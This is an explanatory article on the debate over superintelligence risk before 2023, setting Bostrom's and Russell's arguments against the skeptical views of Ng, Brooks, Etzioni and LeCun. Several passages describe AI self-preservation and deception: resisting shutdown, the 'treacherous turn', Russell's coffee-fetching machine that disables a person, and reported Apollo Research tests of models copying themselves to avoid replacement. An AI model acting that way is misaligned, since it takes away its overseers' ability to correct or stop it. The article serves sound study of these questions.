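# Skeptical AI researchers and government advice on superintelligence risk before 2023

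## What was the dispute about superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task. Nobody had built such a system in the decade before 2023, and people who studied AI professionally disagreed over whether the prospect deserved attention. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and others argued that a superintelligence could cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Several prominent AI researchers told the public and officials that this risk did not merit present concern. These skeptics included Andrew Ng, who led AI teams at Google and then at the Chinese company Baidu; Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly of MIT; and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Governments were developing their first AI policies in the same years and wanted expert opinion.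 A White House report of October 2016 cited expert opinion as a reason to set the long-term risk aside.

Nearly all AI of the period was narrow, meaning that engineers built each system for one kind of task, such as playing Go or labeling images. A narrow system can be far better than any human at its task and useless at everything else. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, gave chess programs, search ranking and speech transcription as examples of specialized AI, and observed that many such systems were already superhuman within their limits. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

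Some writers preferred to define the thresholds by jobs. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in California, used the wording of a recent survey in his World Economic Forum article *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. Human-level AI could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and superintelligence would greatly surpass every person in most professions. Neither definition requires consciousness, emotion or a robot body. Much of the public argument, however, was about machines that become conscious and angry, which Bostrom and Muehlhauser did not predict.

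### Good's intelligence explosion

The worry began among computing researchers. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. Once a machine could design a better machine, Good (1959) wrote, an "explosion" would follow. It might end in utopia or in extermination, and Good thought the important thing was to make the machines aim to serve human beings.

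The better-known version is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Gizmodo reprinted the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers who quote the passage often omit this condition. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, so Good was not urging anyone to stop.

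The definition does guarantee the first redesign, but whether an explosion follows depends on how much each redesign adds. Suppose the first one adds 10 units of ability. If every later redesign adds half as much as the one before (10, 5, 2.5 and so on), the total gain never passes 20. If every redesign adds a tenth more than the one before, the total grows without limit. Good gives no reason to expect the second pattern over the first, and doesn't say how long each round would take. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), pointed to chess as a case of slow progress, since programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. The comparison is imperfect because people improved those programs, whereas Good's machines would redesign themselves.

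### Bostrom's case

Good left open what an ultraintelligent machine would do. Bostrom took up that question in a 2012 paper and then in his book *Superintelligence* (July 2014). Two guides to the book, an argument map in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* and a series on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), break its central argument into theses. Combined, the theses are roughly as follows.

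1. Superintelligence is a serious possibility this century, since several technical routes lead to it and intelligent systems can help to improve themselves.
2. A system's intelligence does not determine its final goals.
3. Very different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, above all getting resources.
4. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it.
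5. Extinction is therefore a plausible default outcome, unless the designers have given the system the right goal.

Bostrom called the second step the orthogonality thesis. Many people first object that a really intelligent machine would see that its goal was stupid or wrong. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) answered by using "intelligence" to mean only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could have that skill but lack whatever faculty grasps moral truths, even if some moral truths would move any fully rational being. His argument shows that a brilliant machine with a worthless goal is possible, but not how likely engineers are to build one.

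Bostrom's argument relied on the difficulty of writing down a good goal. An extract from his book on a Manchester University page, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the system is weak, it can only do this by being useful and pleasant. Once it is capable enough, it can put electrodes into the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the written goal far more reliably. The system understands its instructions, but the désigners wrote down something other than what they wanted.

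They would then want to correct the mistake, but the third step of the argument implies that the machine would have reason to resist. Bostrom named this step the instrumental convergence thesis and listed five aims that would serve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. If people switch off a machine that exists to make paperclips, or rewrite its goal, there will be fewer paperclips. Its present goal therefore gives it reason to prevent both, even if it neither fears nor hates anybody. A modest goal does not clearly help. Bostrom considered an agent told to make just 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could spend further resources on counting them repeatedly, because each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. It would continue as long as the checks did not use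 up anything it cared about.

Bostrom qualified his argument in ways that summaries tend to omit. He wrote that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these aims, whereas in the Karlsruhe map all superintelligent systems share them. He also conceded that the reasoning is less clear for an agent with rivals of similar power, which may not find it worthwhile to seize resources. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth step, because the route to extinction is much less direct if many systems of similar strength arrive together or if ability grows slowly enough for people to respond.

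In response to the argument that developers would test a system first, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn." A weak system with a bad goal has reason to cooperate, because cooperation keeps it running until it is strong enough to do otherwise. Good behavior in the laboratory would then be poor evidence of good behavior later. Bostrom may be right, but engineers have some reason to dislike his hypothesis because it is hard to test. A long record of safe and helpful machines fits it about as well as it fits the view that there will be no trouble.

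GiveWell's review found other weak points. Loss of control seems to require a system that works across a very wide range of subjects and acts as an agent, meaning it lists possible actions, predicts their consequences, scores them and takes the highest-scoring one. A system that only reads scientific papers and proposes experiments does none of this outside its field, and such systems might be built first and change the situation. A machine might also satisfy a bad goal by tampering with its own score instead of acting on the world. GiveWell still thought the danger was plausible enough, and the stakes high enough, to justify preparing.

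### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Few people outside a handful of small institutes had followed any of this before 2014. In May of that year, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell used the release of the film *Transcendence* to restate Good's argument in a newspaper article, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem. The headline named only Hawking, who was a physicist, like Tegmark and Wilczek. Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook.

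Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book in August, according to City AM's *Elon Musk*. In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity and compared developing it to summoning a demon, a comparison that made the headlines. He also suggested that there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level, according to the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. In December Hawking was asked about the new software that helped him to communicate, and replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", as the BBC reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

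Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in voicing concern while answering questions on Reddit in January 2015. Quartz printed his full reply in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*, though the reply is milder than the headline. Gates expected machines to do many jobs first, which should be positive if people managed it well, and thought their intelligence would become a concern a few decades later. The Week's *Bill Gates* contrasted this with a remark made days earlier by Eric Horvitz, a senior AI researcher at Microsoft, who did not believe that AI presented any great risk.

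The public heard the argument from a physicist, a car and rocket manufacturer and a software magnate, as well as from a philosopher's book. None of the four did AI research. A practitioner (someone who builds or studies AI systems) could respond by pointing this out, without addressing the steps in Good's and Bostrom's reasoning. Russell's involvement shows that practitioners and outsiders were never cleanly divided. Many machine-learning researchers also signed an open letter in January 2015 calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". But the letter's research agenda covered many subjects, and GiveWell could not tell how many signatories thought that loss of control was a problem worth working on.

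### Four separate claims

"Superintelligence is nothing to worry about" can mean at least four things: that it is impossible, that it is far off, that it would not be dangerous, or that it is too early to work on it or make policy about it. Speakers moved easily between these claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The four scientists who wrote in The Independent held that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. Someone can agree that such a machine is possible and still expect the first one to be 500 years away.

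Muehlhauser's article gives a real example of accepting "far off" while rejecting "premature". He reported that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted research to begin at once because they thought making such systems safe would take several decades of study and coordination. On this view, a distant date doesn't show that research can wait unless somebody also estimates how long the preparation takes. If human-level AI is 60 years away, waiting does almost no harm if the preparation takes 10 years, but there are only 10 years to spare if it takes 50. The date is also uncertain. Bostrom urged people to spread their probability over a wide range of dates, and a person whose best guess is 60 years may well see a one-in-ten chance of 20. Policy therefore depends on the chance that human-level AI arrives before the preparation is finished, which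 can be uncomfortably high even when the best guess is many decades away.

Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, disagreed that full artificial intelligence was far off but was hopeful that it would not be dangerous. He told the BBC that it would come within the next few decades. He admitted that nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them, but he bet on a good result.

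Someone can also believe that superintelligence would be deadly but that it is too early to work on the problem. Muehlhauser raised the possibility that the world would cooperate once the danger was near, as it did under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. A person who expects this can accept every step of Bostrom's argument and still leave the problem to future engineers. While looking for good skeptical arguments, GiveWell drew a related distinction between showing that a risk will probably not materialize and showing that it is not worth preparing for. An unlikely risk can still justify preparation, which is why people insure their houses against fire.

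### How governments take scientific advice

A researcher who held any of these views could present it to a government in several ways. *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the European Union* (Reillon, 2015) groups sources of advice by how close they are to the people they advise. Academies and learned societies are outside government and mostly choose their own subjects. Expert panels are independent, but a government or parliament commissions them, sets their remit and often gives them a deadline. Advisory offices and individual scientific advisers work inside the government and can advise it informally.

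The most relevant American office is of the last kind. Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976. In *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, Shea and Sargent (2016) quote the law that defines its director's primary function as advising, within the Executive Office of the President, on the scientific and technical aspects of issues that need attention at the highest level. A companion body, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), coordinates science policy across the federal agencies.

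Parliaments mostly work through committees. According to the UK Parliament's *Guidance for giving evidence to a House of Commons select committee*, a Commons committee usually picks a topic, invites written evidence from the public, questions panels of knowledgeable witnesses and publishes a report with recommendations. The government should reply within two months. Governments also hold open consultations, in which companies, universities, campaign groups and private citizens can send in their views. Officials or legislators choose the members of a panel and the witnesses at a hearing, so their idea of who counts as an expert shapes what they hear. Respondents to an open consultation choose themselves, and officials decide afterwards whose answers to rely on.

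Reillon noted that in all such bodies, each expert usually knows one field in depth, while large problems cross several. Experts may also give false reassurance. Reillon's example was the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, after members of an official risk committee had concluded that a big earthquake was unlikely. Prosecutors charged them with manslaughter. An appeals court later acquitted six of the seven defendants, but the case left science advisers across Europe asking what they owed to the people who acted on their advice.

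## What did Ng, Brooks and Etzioni argue?

Andrew Ng, Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni gave similar advice for different reasons. Ng mainly argued that it was too early to work on superintelligence risk. Brooks argued that dangerous machines were centuries away, and Etzioni argued that a machine can be very intelligent without being dangerous. None of these arguments relied on superintelligence being impossible. Because their premises differ, a rebuttal of one may not answer the other two.

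### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

In an interview with the news site Fusion, Ng said that he saw no realistic path from the software his colleagues were writing to software that turns evil, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a pressing problem in some future century, with Mars colonized and people dying of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." Robohub's *The case against killer robots* listed the interview on February 27, 2015, and Splinter's *The case against killer robots* has the full text.

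As premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this.

1. Current methods do not lead to human-level AI, let alone to a machine that turns evil.
2. Such a machine is therefore very far off, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years.
3. Nobody knows how to do useful work on a danger that distant.
4. So it is too early to work on it.

Ng supported the first premise with machine translation. Translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, and they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that human learning must use a very different algorithm. He was probably right, but a less efficient algorithm could reach the same level with enough data and computing power. The example also doesn't show how long researchers would take to find a better method. The interviewer had asked whether Ng foresaw sentient AI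 in 40 years, and remarked that Ng hadn't answered the question.

Ng guessed that the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and added "I don't know." Such an uncertain guess gives little basis for ruling out 50 years.

Ng stated the third premise only about himself, saying that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, but the argument requires this to be true of everybody. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 discussion on the forum LessWrong (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"), one reader thought Ng's statement seemed accurate even to someone who had looked into the issue. The reader added that Ng had not asked whether the problem might be worth working on unproductively. This may be reasonable, since the first people in a new field usually spend years finding out which questions they can answer.

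The phrase "turn evil" was a bigger problem, because Muehlhauser had written in his World Economic Forum article two months before the interview that an advanced AI probably wouldn't "wake up" or be malicious. His concern was that it could do harm as a side effect of pursuing a goal. Ng's remarks about evil and sentience don't address that concern, but his remarks about algorithms do, because a machine has to be very capable before its side effects can threaten everybody.

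### What the slogan dropped

Ng repeated the comparison for years in different words. In another version from 2015, which Montgomery (2023) quotes on a personal blog, he began with the difference between intelligence and sentience and allowed that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future." The short form dates from March 9, 2016, when Ng said at a technology conference in San Francisco, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Higginbotham (2016) reported the remark in Fortune the same day, in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

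In the interview, Ng had explained why he personally did not work on the problem. The slogan is about whether anyone should worry. It leaves out his claim about algorithms, his admission that he did not know the date and his point about productive work, and keeps only the suggestion that the fear is absurd. Ng was more accommodating in the rest of his talk. According to Higginbotham, he accepted that robots might someday be intelligent enough to worry about, and said "I don't object to people starting committees to study this," though he did not want to sit on one. That remark would have been much more useful than the Mars slogan to an official deciding whether to fund such a committee.

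"Killer robots" is also a common name for autonomous weapons. Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017), in *AI's Promise and Risks*, described an open letter in which 116 technology figures asked the United Nations to ban such weapons, and then offered Ng as an example of someone less concerned. But Ng had been talking about software that turns on people, not weapons that kill their owners' intended targets. Blumenthal and colleagues also quote a version of Ng's remark that ends with "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out," which appears in neither the Fusion interview nor the Fortune report. Those words make the claim much stronger, because someone who has no idea how to start on a problem may also not know whether there will be time later.

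Etzioni changed the remark again in an October 2017 lecture. He said Ng had compared work against evil AI to disrupting the space program to prevent overpopulation on Mars. This version implies that safety work would get in the way of AI research, which Ng did not mention in the interview.

Ng did think the topic caused a different kind of harm. He told a Stanford audience in 2017 that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of job losses (Lynch, 2017). He had already called jobs the bigger worry in the Fusion interview. This is a reason to talk more about jobs, whether or not superintelligence is dangerous.

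### Russell's answer to Ng

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the 2014 newspaper article with Hawking, answered the Mars remark at length in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He imagined that astronomers had found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, because we can't know in advance how long it will take.

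The example shows that a danger can be far off without it being too early to prepare. Muehlhauser had made the same point when he argued that preparation might take several decades. However, the example doesn't answer Ng's premise that useful work is not yet possible. Astronomers would know the asteroid's orbit and could estimate its mass, so engineers would know what to design for, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what kind of system a superintelligence would be.

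To answer that premise, one has to name some useful work. Muehlhauser's article linked to lists of technical and strategic studies that researchers could begin at once. Russell proposed his own program, in which AI researchers would stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective, because people cannot write down an objective completely and correctly. A skeptic could still reasonably doubt that a particular project done so early would apply to the systems that eventually arrived, but somebody would have to read the project to settle that.

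Russell also called the analogy false, because nobody was moving billions of people to Mars, while researchers were already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This is a good reply to the slogan, which depends on a crowded Mars seeming absurd, but it is weaker against what Ng said in the interview. There he supposed that colonization had succeeded and still left the problem to the people who would face it.

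Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell responded to claims that no path leads from current systems to dangerous ones in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), using an example from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine." Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. So a leading expert can fail to see a path the day before someone finds it. But one case can't show how often this happens, and experts have presumably dismissed many ideas that never came to anything.

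### Brooks on performance and competence

Brooks gave a fuller account of what AI lacked. He wrote his first essay for the website of his company, Rethink Robotics. Robohub republished it as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) on November 11, a few weeks after Musk's remark about summoning a demon. Brooks advised readers to relax. His main targets were deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of artificial neurons on large amounts of data, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

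1. Deep learning sorts inputs into classes and fits curves to data. It gives a machine no intentions and no grasp of what the classes mean.
2. A malevolent AI would need intentions, an understanding of the world and of people, and hands or tools good enough to outmaneuver them.
3. Faster computers will not supply these abilities. Scientists have to discover how each one works, and that is slow.
4. So malevolent AI will not appear in the next few hundred years.

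Brooks took much of his evidence from robots his own companies had made. The Roomba vacuum cleaner finds its way around moved furniture, avoids stairs and circles over a patch of floor until the dirt is gone. Brooks thought it might have more volition than any other robot in the world, yet it doesn't know that people or houses exist. He also described Cyc, a project in which researchers had spent 20 years writing down common sense as logical sentences without producing a system with even a simple understanding of the world. People had flown winged aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, as birds do, and the landing required new mathematics as well as faster computers. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next 30 years would bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

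These examples are good evidence about the AI of 2014 but much weaker evidence about the speed of future progress. Brooks also gave a reason to doubt his own estimate of "a few hundred years." He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had predicted much the same dates as everyone else, and most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks took this to mean that "no one knows, they just guess." If so, his own estimate was also a guess. A month later, Muehlhauser drew the more consistent conclusion that people should distrust confident claims that human-level AI was near and equally confident claims that it was very far away.

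Brooks's best argument is that people see a machine perform one task well, credit it with the general competence a human would need for that task, and conclude that human-level AI must be close. He made this argument in Brooks (2015), *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, and more fully in Brooks (2017), *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which he posted on September 7, 2017. MIT Technology Review ran a version a month later as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. In his example, a person looks at a photograph and says it shows people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone would assume that this person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether people can eat one and whether a three-month-old baby could play. A program of 2017 could produce the same caption without being able to answer any of those questions.

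The argument works against anyone who concluded that general AI must be near because a program had won at Go. But neither Good nor Bostrom reasoned that way, and Bostrom did not claim that superintelligence was imminent. Discrediting one reason to expect general AI soon also does not show that it is far off.

Brooks separately argued that people were wrong to assume AI would keep improving exponentially. He used the iPod as an example. The model that cost about $400 held 10 gigabytes in 2003, and its storage doubled every year to reach 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year held 256, because customers already had enough room for their music. There was even less reason to expect AI to progress at a regular rate, since deep learning took 30 years to develop, nobody had predicted its success, and no law determines how often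 such breakthroughs happen. These points are fair, but if breakthroughs arrive without warning, the next one could come in 50 years or next spring, and neither Brooks nor anyone else could rule out next spring.

In the 2017 essay, Brooks also gave a rough measure of how far AI was from Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines redesign themselves. He said no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. This claim is more useful than the general claims about centuries because a reader could later check it.

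### Brooks on deployment and surprise

Brooks also argued that even a very capable AI would spread slowly. The US Air Force planned to fly B-52 bombers of a type introduced in 1961 until at least 2040. New factories still relied on control equipment designed in 1968 to imitate electrical relays, and rewiring a factory took consultants and tradespeople weeks. A German team had driven an autonomous van 20 kilometers along a public freeway in 1987, and 30 years later nobody had deployed self-driving cars at scale. Brooks called the idea of an AI taking over the world's resources to make paperclips a "nutty fantasy" because people would be handling the physical wiring for decades.

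He added that superintelligence would not arrive in an otherwise unchanged world. Merely grumpy and annoying machines would come first, then more belligerent ones, long before any that wanted to get rid of people. People would gain experience with the earlier machines and adjust.

Both points bear on the most important step in Bostrom's argument, that the first superintelligence could gain a lead so large that nobody could stop it. Slow factories and many rival systems make such a lead harder to get. This is a more serious challenge to Bostrom than the estimate of several centuries, and Russell's 2019 article doesn't answer it. But slow hardware protects people only from a system that needs new hardware. Brooks noted that software companies release new features almost hourly at close to zero cost, and a system that acted through existing computers, or by persuading people, could spread at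 that speed. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is also a reason to expect that the grumpy machines might not show their grumpiness, because a weak system with a bad goal gains by cooperating.

In the essay's discussion of misaligned goals, Brooks quoted an unnamed proponent of the paperclip example and replied that no such program could ever exist. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society for a goal people had given it would have to understand "the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans."

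Russell replied that the machine might fully understand the problems it was causing for people, but people had left those problems out of its goal. A machine that chooses whatever best serves its goal has no reason to give weight to anything else, so understanding alone would not make it stop. This answers Brooks's argument as he stated it. Russell went further and called the result inevitable, which is true only of a machine that optimizes a fixed goal. A defender of Brooks could say that engineers able to build a machine with such a deep understanding of people could also make it act on that understanding. They might be able to, but they would have to engineer that behavior, and Brooks treated it as an automatic result of intelligence.

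Brooks was also scornful of Russell's preferred research. He argued that teams could not prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers, so nobody would prove much about a large AI system. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them. The argument about programs is a strong objection to mathematical proof as a method, but the comparison with horses is weak. Horses are stronger than their riders but not more intelligent, and the dispute was about greater intelligence.

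Brooks accepted that general AI was "of course" possible in principle, although people might not be smart enough to build it. When a reader warned in the comments below the essay that similar reasoning could dismiss global warming, Brooks replied that warming had long had data behind it, while there was no evidence at all that superintelligent machines were possible. He came close to calling them impossible, but said only that evidence was lacking. Throughout, he mainly argued that the machines were far off, and he also argued that they would not be dangerous in the way Bostrom feared.

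### Etzioni on intelligence and autonomy

Etzioni entered the debate early with his essay "AI won't exterminate us. It will empower us.", which the Allen Institute for AI's *Oren Etzioni* page dates to December 9, 2014, the month of Hawking's BBC interview. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a public lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology on October 4, 2017, Etzioni (2017) explained his central distinction between intelligence and autonomy. He said everyone expects the two to go together in machines because they do in people, but they need not.

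Etzioni used a table to distinguish intelligence from autonomy. His example of high autonomy and low intelligence was teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, was the opposite. It could choose its next move, but it could not decide to play another game, cross a street or explain what it had done, and it did not know that it had won. Computer viruses aren't intelligent, but they do great damage because they copy themselves from machine to machine. Etzioni argued that people shudder at AI weapons because the weapons might decide to kill with no human involved, whereas more intelligence could help them avoid killing civilians.

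Etzioni argued that danger comes from autonomy, and that a machine can have any amount of intelligence with almost no autonomy. He concluded that making AI more intelligent does not by itself make it dangerous, and so superintelligence would not be a threat. He said self-driving cars, for example, would become safer and safer but never band together to take over the White House, because people would still tell them where to go.

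Bostrom had argued that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. Etzioni argued that it does not determine how freely the machine acts, and even used the same word, "orthogonal." Bostrom could accept both premises. GiveWell had already raised the possibility of highly capable systems that answer questions but do not act as agents. The distinction between intelligence and autonomy is sound. The disagreement is over whether people will choose to tightly limit how freely intelligent machines act. Etzioni needed to assume that they will, but did not defend the assumption.

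Even if an AI system can be intelligent without being autonomous, engineers have obvious reasons to build systems that are both. An assistant that asks permission for every step saves its owner little work, and a company whose software can finish a whole job alone will win customers from competitors whose software can't. Etzioni described similar pressure when he opposed a pause in AI development. He said that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and that the United States would slow down at its peril. A country that can't risk slowing its research may not be able to risk tight limits on autonomy either.

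In one of his own examples, Etzioni imagines telling the assistant on his laptop to use less of the hard drive. It deletes a dataset that took years to assemble, along with a funding proposal and all the copies, and reports success. The assistant has done exactly what it was told, with no evil intent. Etzioni blamed machines' lack of common sense, a real defect that he expected to be very hard to fix. With better common sense, the assistant would know that he wanted to keep the dataset. But Russell's point about Brooks also applies here, because knowing what the owner wants helps only if the machine's goal includes it.

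Etzioni wanted to regulate applications of AI, such as cars and toys, but not AI research. He also wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch. Russell thought that a superintelligent machine would anticipate the switch and prevent its use. He compared the proposal to beating AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. The comparison is unfair to Etzioni for the systems of 2017, which nobody had trouble switching off. But researchers would have to work out how to make the switch impregnable to a machine that can plan around its operators, so Etzioni's proposal gave safety researchers a problem to work on.

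He was also less dismissive about the long run than he seemed in his lecture. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* (2016), he said that existential risks were decades away, if not centuries. Asked about a thousand years or the indefinite future, he agreed that AI could "absolutely" spell doom. His evidence that human-level AI was distant included a poll of his colleagues and a contest his institute had run. More than 780 teams had tried to build software that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and none scored above 60 percent, even on the multiple-choice questions alone. The contest is better evidence than an opinion because it measured ability directly, but a single result can't show how fast the software was improving.

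Etzioni later proposed watching for warning signs. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, these included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, limited versions of the Turing test and programs that can formulate their own learning problems. This is the most careful form of the view that action is premature, because he said what would change his mind. Russell's asteroid analogy is a direct objection to it, because the signs might appear too late for people to finish preparing. The summary also offers a point in Etzioni's favor, that anyone who got self-driving cars and AI doctors into general use would already have solved limited versions of the safety problem. It is disputed whether those solutions would still work for a much more capable system.

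Some of Etzioni's arguments were about AI's benefits rather than its risk. He complained that predictions of doom ignored the lives AI could save, and his lecture cited medical errors and more than 30,000 road deaths a year. These are reasons not to halt AI, but Bostrom and Russell had not proposed halting it. Russell replied that safety engineers at nuclear plants are not against electricity, and that accidents such as Chernobyl had kept nuclear power from delivering many of its benefits.

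### LeCun and the origin of harmful goals

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Facebook, went further than Etzioni and tried to explain why a machine would lack the urge to take over. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for Scientific American, LeCun (2019) traced the human drive for dominance to evolution. Intelligence helped our ancestors gain status and reproduce, so people assume that intelligence and the drive to dominate always go together. But the essay argues that intelligence does not generate this drive "any more than horns do." Orangutans are intelligent and mostly solitary, and female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. According to the essay, AI has no survival instinct because it has not been through natural selection, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. This supports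 the claim that superintelligence would not be dangerous. A reader's notes on a video in the 2015 LessWrong discussion suggest that LeCun had also thought that human-level AI was not near, and that people should talk about the issues but not yet act on them.

The essay refutes the idea, taken from films, that every intelligent being wants power. Bostrom's argument needs no such instinct, because a machine with almost any goal has reason to keep running. LeCun, whom Russell quoted in his own article, held that AI would have destructive "emotions" such as a self-preservation instinct only if people built them in. Russell replied that the machine would acquire them anyway, as subgoals of whatever objective people did build in, so LeCun's condition does not address Bostrom's argument.

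The two men then argued about it on Facebook, where Russell illustrated the point with a toy example. A machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the machine has a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 1 in 100, the machine's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button.

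LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that they could add new terms to the goal whenever they saw bad behavior. He is right about the toy example. If the designers subtract 0.05 for pressing the button, the expected score is 0.95 for pressing and 0.99 for waiting, so the machine waits. But this works only if the designers think of the button first. A machine that is better than its designers at finding plans may find a harmful one that they did not think to penalize, and if it can also resist correction, they may not get to add the missing term. LeCun's answer moved the dispute from whether harmful subgoals arise to whether engineers can catch them all in time, which is a much better question, and one that the essay's point about evolution does not help settle.

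Others still defend LeCun's original position. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* argues that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control, so they need not develop their own ambitions. This argument assumes the design is right, whereas Bostrom and Russell were worried about systems that their designers got wrong. According to Futurism's *Drive to Survive*, tests by Apollo Research, which checks AI models for dangerous behavior, found that OpenAI models would try to copy themselves to another drive to avoid being replaced by a more obedient model. The article attributes such behavior to patterns in the training data and warns against reading it as a biological drive. If that explanation is correct, LeCun was right that the machines have no survival instinct, but they can still act to preserve themselves.

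## What did surveys of AI researchers show?

Ng, Brooks and Etzioni spoke as experts, so it matters whether other experts agreed with them. Etzioni said they did in an MIT Technology Review article published on September 20, 2016, headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity," which cited a poll of senior colleagues. Surveys that other researchers ran before and after his poll support the skeptics on one point, since most AI researchers thought that human-level AI was decades away. However, the researchers who answered questions about harm typically gave catastrophe a small but nonzero chance.

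### Etzioni's poll

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, elects fellows for contributions to the field that usually span at least ten years. In March 2016 it sent 193 of them an anonymous one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41 percent) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

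Etzioni added the last two groups together, for a total of 74 of the 80 fellows. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeated his conclusion that 92 percent thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. But 60 of the 80 picked some future period, so three quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive.

Most fellows answered "more than 25 years," a category with no upper limit that covered anyone who expected superintelligence in 26 years or in 1,000. One fellow commented, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Stuart Russell, who had been warning about the risk since 2014, also answered "more than 25 years."

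The fellows also had no way to express uncertainty. A fellow who saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence by 2041 and an even chance by 2070 would probably have answered "more than 25 years," and so would one who saw no chance before 2500. A government would want to treat these two opinions very differently.

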